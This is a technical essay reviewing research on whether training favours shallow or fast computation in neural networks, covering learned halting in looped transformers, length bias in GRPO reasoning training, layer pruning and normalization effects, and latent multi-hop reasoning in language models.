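*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) gives the network a probability of stopping at each step. The loss averages the error over all the steps at which the network might stop, and adds β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the stopping probabilities are from a geometric prior. With its parameter λ set to 0.1, the prior gives a 10% chance of stopping at each step reached, for an average of 10 steps.

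Banino and colleagues say they do not explicitly minimize the number of steps, but their geometric prior does penalize extra steps. Apart from a constant, the divergence from the prior equals the average number of steps times −ln(1 − λ), minus the entropy of the stopping time, a measure of its uncertainty. When the divergence is weighted by β = 0.01, as in their parity experiments, each additional step adds about 0.001 to the loss through the first term if λ is 0.1, and about 0.023 if λ is 0.9.

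On parity, networks with λ = 0.1 learned to use about 3 steps, well below the prior's average of 10. The penalty may explain this, because it is 0.007 lower for a network that always stops at step 3 than for one that always stops at step 10. Networks failed only with λ = 0.9, where the prior's average is about one step. In a separate test, networks trained on 1 to 48 bits were almost perfect on 49 to 96 bits, and used about 5 steps. A moderate penalty therefore shortened the computation but still allowed more steps when the task needed them.

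### Shallow computation without a price

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) brought learned halting to large language models. Its Ouro models have 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters and run the same stack of layers up to four times. After each loop, an exit gate gives the probability of stopping, and the training loss weights each loop's error by that probability.

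Without a penalty for using more loops, the gate comes to favour the last one. Later loops predict slightly better, so the gate gives them more weight, and they then receive more training and improve further. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added a term that rewards spreading exits across the loops, which is equivalent to using a uniform prior. They also tried geometric priors on a model with 776 million parameters. The training loss levelled off higher than with the uniform prior, and the gap grew as the prior favoured early exits more strongly.

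Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite drift in a similar model in *Closing the Loop*. They used the even prior with a low weight of 0.05 and started training at the full learning rate. The gate soon sent all exits to the first loop and kept doing so until they stopped the run at step 2,267. The later loops no longer received a training signal, so the model trained as an ordinary transformer.

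The collapse was a failure of optimization, although it looks like a preference for fast computation. Nothing in the loss penalized depth, and the prior pulled the gate away from the first loop. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps made the collapse temporary, and with a prior weight of 0.15 it prevented the collapse altogether. This change to the learning rate affects neither how the loss treats extra loops nor what the model can express.

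At step 2,000, the collapse did not show in the loss, which was about the same as in runs that had recovered. The later loops had therefore not yet become useful. After full training, a model that had kept its later loops solved 61% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark after one loop and 83% after four. The drift to the last loop and the collapse to the first both happen because the loop that gets ahead receives more of the training, much as a feature learned early can keep a network from learning others.

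Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, found a similar collapse when they trained a stopping rule by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the rule for low error and did not penalize extra loops, but it still settled on a small number of loops unless they also rewarded randomness. Without that reward, accuracy on inputs longer than those in training was only 12.5%, even when they scored the model at whichever loop gave the best answers. A small reward for randomness raised accuracy to 45%, and a larger one raised it to 31%.

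Training a gate along with the network also affects what the network learns. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained looped networks on modular arithmetic with fixed loss weights for the loops and added a stopping rule afterwards. Stopping once the network was confident often worked as well as, or better than, a gate trained jointly with the network. By fitting new gates to frozen networks, they found that where joint training did worse, the main cause was its effect on the network, and the gate's simplicity mattered much less.

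Extra loops can also make a solution easier for gradient descent to find, because they add serial depth. In an experiment without a halting gate, Kohli and colleagues trained networks to combine pairs of facts that had never appeared together in training. Networks with two loops took about 7,000 passes through the data to learn this, while those with four took about 2,000 and also finished in less time. The network with a single loop never learned it.

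### Exit depth is a poor measure of need

A model's exit depth does not reliably show how much computation a token needed. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, found that Ouro models exit mostly after two or three loops, however difficult the token is. They attribute this to the prior over exit depths, which applies to each token separately and so pushes every token toward the same spread of exits. They propose applying the prior to the average over many tokens, so that easy and hard tokens can differ.

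*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a variant of Ouro that solved 38% of a set of questions with one loop and 84% with two. Using the gate to choose which questions got more loops was not reliably better than choosing them at random. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), the released code runs every loop and then picks which loop's output to use, so exiting early saves no time.

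Ouro's second training stage does discourage extra loops. Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train the gate to continue only if another loop lowers the loss by more than about 0.005. Because the rest of the model no longer changes, this threshold can affect when the model stops but not which algorithm it runs.

Other developers fix the number of loops in advance. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, gave their largest looped model, with 20 billion parameters, two loops. They chose its width and number of layers so that a training step took about as long as in an ordinary model with 30 billion parameters. Training time therefore influenced the architecture, but the loss used to train the weights included no penalty for computation.

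### Longer answers without a price on length

A language model that reasons in writing controls its own runtime, because every token it writes takes another forward pass. The best-known example of how training affects this runtime is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a reward with two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers, neither of which penalized length.

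*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model's average answer grew longer during training as its performance improved. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A strong preference for little computation would have kept the answers short, but the higher reward for longer answers could have outweighed a weak preference.

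But a model may write longer answers for reasons other than their usefulness. DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the answer's advantage. Training makes tokens more likely if they come from answers with a positive advantage and less likely if they come from answers with a negative one.

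Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this objective has a length bias because it averages over the tokens of each answer. With an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.01 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.001 in one of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token, so wrong answers can grow without becoming more useful. Removing the averaging made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Some of the growth in length is therefore a side effect of the objective, not evidence that training favours long computation.

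Reinforcement learning doesn't always make answers longer, either. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on models already trained to follow instructions. Their answers became much shorter early in training and stayed short, while accuracy improved. The bias in GRPO would also shorten correct answers, because it reinforces each token more strongly when the answer is short, so this result isn't clear evidence of a preference for speed. When the researchers rewarded length directly, the answers grew but accuracy barely changed.

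Changes in runtime can be misleading, because a model's answers can keep getting longer after the extra length stops improving its reward. Marchenko and colleagues trained a looped model with GRPO on mathematics problems and capped its answers at 8,192 tokens. The average answer grew from about 500 tokens to 3,000 as the reward rose. By step 120 it had reached 6,500 tokens, and three quarters of the answers hit the cap before they were finished. The average reward fell from 0.69 to 0.23.

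Over the same run, the probability of exiting at the last loop fell from 0.29 to 0.03. The model was using less computation per token but writing more tokens, a combination that no single preference about runtime would predict. Marchenko and colleagues attribute the shift to earlier exits to the loss. Later loops gave higher probability to the tokens the model had written, so when an answer was below average, the gate could reduce the loss by shifting weight to earlier loops. Above-average answers should push the gate the other way, so this explains the shift only if below-average answers had more influence.

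In a second run, they stopped this gradient from reaching the gate, and the probability of exiting at the last loop stayed near 0.29. Accuracy on a standard set of math problems rose from 26% to 75%, compared with 42% in the first run. They also changed several other settings, including how the loss averages over tokens, so the gate may not account for the whole difference.

### What a charge for length would change

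The cap on answer length works like a limit on loops, in that a model gains nothing by finishing far below it. An explicit penalty for each token would reward every reduction in length.

The second run suggests roughly how large such a penalty could be before it reduced accuracy. At step 60, the model solved 68.0% of the test problems, and its answers during training averaged 1,141 tokens. At step 140, it solved 74.6% and averaged 1,979 tokens. Accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points while answers grew by about 840 tokens, a gain of roughly 0.8 points per 100 tokens. If the penalty were larger than that, the earlier model would score better overall. This estimate is rough because the lengths come from the training problems, not the test problems.

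GRPO could also give a very small length penalty a large effect on questions the model already answers reliably. Suppose the model gives four correct answers of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. Without a penalty, all four get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training changes nothing. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, the rewards range from 0.995 to 0.98. Dividing by their small standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, so training strongly favors the shortest answer. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same advantages, because the division cancels its size.

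If two of the four answers were wrong, the difference in reward between right and wrong answers would be much larger than the length penalty, so length would hardly matter. A small penalty would therefore mostly shorten answers to easy questions. Such a penalty is very close to a speed preference in the strict sense. Without it, GRPO has no such preference, apart from side effects of how it averages over tokens.

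### Where the long solutions come from

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model writes at least occasionally. In another of Marchenko and colleagues' experiments, a model that initially succeeded on about 30% of its training attempts gained 12 percentage points on GSM8K within 140 steps. A model that already succeeded on 77% of its attempts at a harder set of problems gained nothing, because many groups of attempts contained only correct answers. A model that never succeeded would also learn nothing from rewards for correctness, because its groups would contain only wrong answers.

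DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a language model already trained on a large amount of human writing, including worked solutions to problems, so it did not have to discover step-by-step reasoning from nothing. For the later model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first stage that used thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. Pretraining provides the kind of help that intermediate supervision gave smaller networks. Without that help, a model may fail even with room to write out its steps, as the transformers that got feedback only on their answers did in the three-cycle task. The increasing length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers is therefore evidence that models adopt long computations when these earn reward and training can find them.

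A model that writes 5,000 tokens instead of 500 makes ten times as many passes through the same layers, but the computation in those layers may be as shallow as before. Longer output is therefore not evidence about which algorithms training selects inside a forward pass.

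## How pretrained language models use their layers

Researchers have skipped, removed and swapped layers in pretrained language models to study what happens inside a forward pass. They often find that the later layers matter surprisingly little, which some take as a sign that training favours shallow computation.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total for the token, called the residual stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mostly studied Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. The outputs changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but little when it was in the second. When they skipped layers only for the tokens up to a certain point in the text, the second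 half had almost no effect on the tokens that followed, apart from a few layers at the very top.

But the second half still affects the next token. Skipping a late layer changed that prediction about as much as skipping an early one. Csordás and colleagues also decoded the residual stream into words after every layer, using a method called the logit lens. The decoded predictions began to approach the final one around the middle of the network. The later layers therefore seem to adjust the next token's probabilities, mostly without building on one another.

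A transformer's wiring favors this division of work. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, point out that information can only move upward through the layers. If a model first represents "bank" as a riverbank at layer 6, layers 1 to 5 can't use that result when they process later words. Results that later tokens need are therefore more useful if they are computed in early layers. This is again pressure from the fixed number of layers, not a separate preference for speed.

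### Removing layers

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), by Andrey Gromov and colleagues, tested how many layers can be removed from a model. Removing up to half of the layers from some models had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, fell as soon as any layers were removed. A test of knowledge alone therefore understates how much other tasks depend on the deep layers.

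Which layers look dispensable also depends on what replaces them. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated about 53,000 pruned models from four families. The best layers to remove were spread over separate parts of the network if nothing replaced them, but formed a single block of neighbouring layers if a linear map did.

A layer that a linear map can replace still does something, but it doesn't add a real step to the computation, because several linear maps in a row are equivalent to one. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) uses this idea to count effective layers. All 12 layers of a 12-layer model were effective, but only 18 layers of a 32-layer model were. The deeper model still had more effective layers and performed better.

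### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves problems step by step inside a forward pass, it should use its later layers more for problems with more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. If only layers 10 and 30 had an effect, and their effects were equal, the score would be 20. The score did not rise for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required the model to combine more facts.

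Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, looking for the layer where each network switches from erasing features in the residual stream to strengthening them. On HellaSwag, the switch came around layer 16 of 28 in the smallest models and layer 43 of 64 in the largest, or roughly two thirds of the way up. Neither harder tasks nor training on long written reasoning consistently moved it. That training seems to improve answers by making better use of written steps rather than by deepening the computation for each token.

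These measurements are rough, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. One logit-lens measure gave the same 32-billion-parameter model an effective depth of 60 layers. It gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model an effective depth of 20 layers on HellaSwag, 1 on GSM8K and 24 on competition mathematics.

A more controlled test did find some adaptation. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories and asked how two of the people were related. Each answer was a single token and required combining 2 to 10 family relations. In several of the larger models, plausible answers appeared a few layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Models also generally used more layers to move information between tokens when there were more relations to combine.

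The effect was clearer after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, with feedback only on the answer. When they updated all the weights, the correct answer appeared in later layers for longer stories. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained only on mathematics used more layers for later steps, but fine-tuning a Llama model mostly did not have this effect. Gradient descent can therefore produce deeper computation when it helps with a task, which counts against a strong preference for low serial depth.

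### How normalization weakens later layers

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trace the weakness of later layers to a common design choice. Most current language models normalize the residual stream before each layer reads it, an arrangement called Pre-LN. If *x*ᵢ is the stream that enters layer *i*, the layer computes

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *x*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ(Norm(*x*ᵢ)).

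Norm rescales its input to a standard size, so at the start of training, every layer adds an output of about the same size to a stream that keeps growing. Suppose the stream starts at size 1 and every layer adds a vector of size 1 in an unrelated direction. The squared size then grows by 1 per layer, so the stream has size √64 = 8 when it reaches the 64th layer. The first layer's output is as large as the stream it is added to, but the 64th layer's output is only an eighth the size of the stream.

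The gradient shows the same effect. The derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input is the identity (which passes the input through unchanged) plus a term from *f*ᵢ. Because Norm divides by the size of the stream, the *f*ᵢ term shrinks as the stream grows. Sun and colleagues prove that if the variance of the stream grows exponentially, the deepest layers come close to the identity. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues note that the usual penalty on large weights discourages this.

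Sun and colleagues tested the explanation by training two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalized. In the Pre-LN model, they could remove most layers after the first with almost no loss of accuracy. In the Post-LN model, which normalized after each addition, they could remove early layers without much harm, but not deep ones. *Mix-LN* (2024) reports a matching pattern in the gradients at the start of training. These are smaller in the later layers under Pre-LN and nearly vanish in the early layers under Post-LN.

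The idle layers in both models were the ones that received weak gradients, as the learnability explanation predicts. If the models preferred to finish early, the last layers would have been idle in both. The comparison doesn't rule out a preference for using few layers in total, because both models had more layers than they needed.

### Getting the depth back

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of layer *i* by 1/√*i*, so layer 16's input is scaled to a quarter of its usual size. In the 130-million-parameter model, this kept the last layer's variance to about 25 instead of 175. Removing deep layers also did more damage, and neighbouring layers became less alike. Predictions improved too, with the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model falling from 2.69 to 2.50.

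A preference for fast algorithms applies only between solutions that fit the data equally well, so it can't explain why the shallow model didn't learn a deeper solution that fits better.

However, LayerNorm Scaling has not worked everywhere. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, applied it to models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and trained them on 10 to 20 times as much text as Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. The loss barely changed, and the models reached their final answers at even earlier layers than without it, possibly because the scaling also shrinks the later layers' inputs, so keeping the stream small need not make those layers do more. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers and ordinary Pre-LN models stopped improving after 256, even with learning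 rates tuned for each method.

Other changes have been more successful. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) changed the path that carries the stream past each Post-LN layer, because the usual path made gradients vanish. Their models trained stably with more than 1,000 layers and did better than Pre-LN models at every depth from 64 to 1,024. *DepthBench* (2026) found that several newer designs for the connections between layers keep deep layers from becoming increasingly alike, as they do in other architectures. These results suggest that how a network uses its depth depends heavily on how signals and gradients travel through it, even if normalization isn't the only factor.

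Kapl and colleagues also changed how they trained a model without changing its final architecture. They started with four layers and repeatedly inserted four more in the middle, copied from existing ones. At 1.7 billion parameters, the better of two versions of this method ended with the same loss as a conventionally trained model, 1.96, but scored 18.6% on mathematical word problems, compared with 13.8% for the conventional model. On one reasoning task, the conventional model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the accuracy of the models grown this way kept rising up to the last layer.

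The two models had the same final architecture, so the difference between them came from the route that training took. Conventional training reached the shallower of two solutions with equal loss, which could be evidence of a preference for speed. But in the other model, training continued after the last new layers were added and did not undo the deeper pattern, though this final stage may have been too short to reveal a weak preference.

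### The claim of a bias to minimal depth

The most direct claim that training favours shallow networks comes from image classification. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how early a network separates its classes. After each layer, they averaged each class's activations and assigned every training example to the class with the nearest average. They defined effective depth as the first layer at which this rule misclassifies no more than a chosen fraction of examples.

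In the 8-bit parity example, the rule does no better than chance on the raw bits, because the average even string and the average odd string are identical. After the counter's hidden layer, the rule classifies 254 of the 256 strings correctly and misses only the strings of all 0s and all 1s. The counter therefore has an effective depth of 1 if we tolerate a 1% error rate.

Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a standard type for images, with different numbers of layers. On CIFAR-10, which contains ten classes of small photographs, all networks with at least eight hidden layers separated the training classes almost perfectly from the eighth layer on. The layer where this separation begins, called the effective depth, hardly changed as layers were added. But in a 10-layer network trained on handwritten digits, it rose from 5 to 10 when 2% of the labels were random.

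A commenter in a forum discussion of speed priors cited research of this kind as evidence that gradient descent is already biased towards minimal depth. The commenter suggested that intervening on the mechanism behind this bias would be the most direct way to adjust how strongly a network favours speed.

The depth at which classes separate marks where an outside observer could read off the label with a simple rule that the network doesn't use. It doesn't measure runtime, because all the later layers still run and the network's output may depend on them. Galanti and colleagues also note that effective depth is a property of a particular network, not of the function it computes, and that training may not find the lowest possible value. Early separation could also reflect what gradient descent can easily learn. If separating the classes a little better in an early layer reduces the loss, gradient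 descent will do it there, even if nothing rewards finishing early.

Language models don't show the same pattern either. The switch that Hu and colleagues measured happened at later layers in larger networks. If training minimized depth, it should have stayed near layer 16, and the extra layers of a larger model should have been mostly idle. Csordás and colleagues found something similar when they used linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had stretched the same computation over more layers. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong bias toward minimal depth, though they are not a clean test because the larger models are also wider and may compute more.

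### Reasoning without writing anything down

Another way to study depth is to count how many steps a model can take before it writes its first word. For example, to name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Each step is called a hop. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions like this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* and required them to answer immediately.

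GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, reached 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four hops. Newer models did not always do better; Claude Opus 4, which got 31% of two-hop questions right, beat its successor, Opus 4.5. Greenblatt warns of a small chance that Gemini sometimes used hidden reasoning, which would inflate its scores.

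Without filler (here, counting from 1 to 300 after the question), Gemini scored only 46% and 18%. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel but doesn't lengthen the longest chain of layers between question and answer, so the gain came from more parallel computation.

A lack of layers doesn't seem to explain why these models stop at three hops. When Greenblatt put the facts Opus 4.5 needed in the prompt as lookup tables, and repeated both the tables and the problem, the model was perfect on two and three hops and more than 75% correct on four. Limited depth could still contribute, because recalling a fact from the weights may take more layers than finding it in a table.

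Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was a real fact they already knew. The architecture and the number of hops were the same in both cases, so limited depth can't fully explain the failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between layers and proposes looping layers to make the representations at different depths more alike.

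A correct answer to a multi-hop question doesn't show that the model worked through the steps in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly and recorded the layer at which each entity first became readable at the last token. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable around layer 4 on average, and the first intermediate answer around layer 19. The model may have used an association that skips the intermediate steps, but answers may not become readable in the order the model computes them.

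### A comparison that could separate the explanations

GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro differ in their training data, architecture, size and training methods, and their developers have not published all the details, so the rise in multi-hop accuracy can't be attributed to any one of these. Even within the Qwen 2.5 family, the larger models are both wider and deeper. Results from small networks don't settle the matter either, because Altabaa and colleagues found that pretrained language models behave differently from small transformers trained from scratch. Long silent computation may also rarely help a model predict its training text, because people tend to write out the steps of difficult problems.

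A better comparison would adapt the test that starts from a working tally and adds a second task that competes for its layers. Researchers would train two models with the same final architecture and data, including problems with a known number of steps. They would train one conventionally and grow the other, as Kapl and colleagues did, until both had the same loss. They would then take the model that used more layers and continue training it conventionally, once with a competing task and once without. If its computation became shallower only with the competing task, while its loss on the original problems stayed the same, that would be evidence of a pressure to save serial depth. If its computation stayed deep despite the competing task, the shallow pattern in the conventionally trained model would more likely reflect what gradient descent can find.
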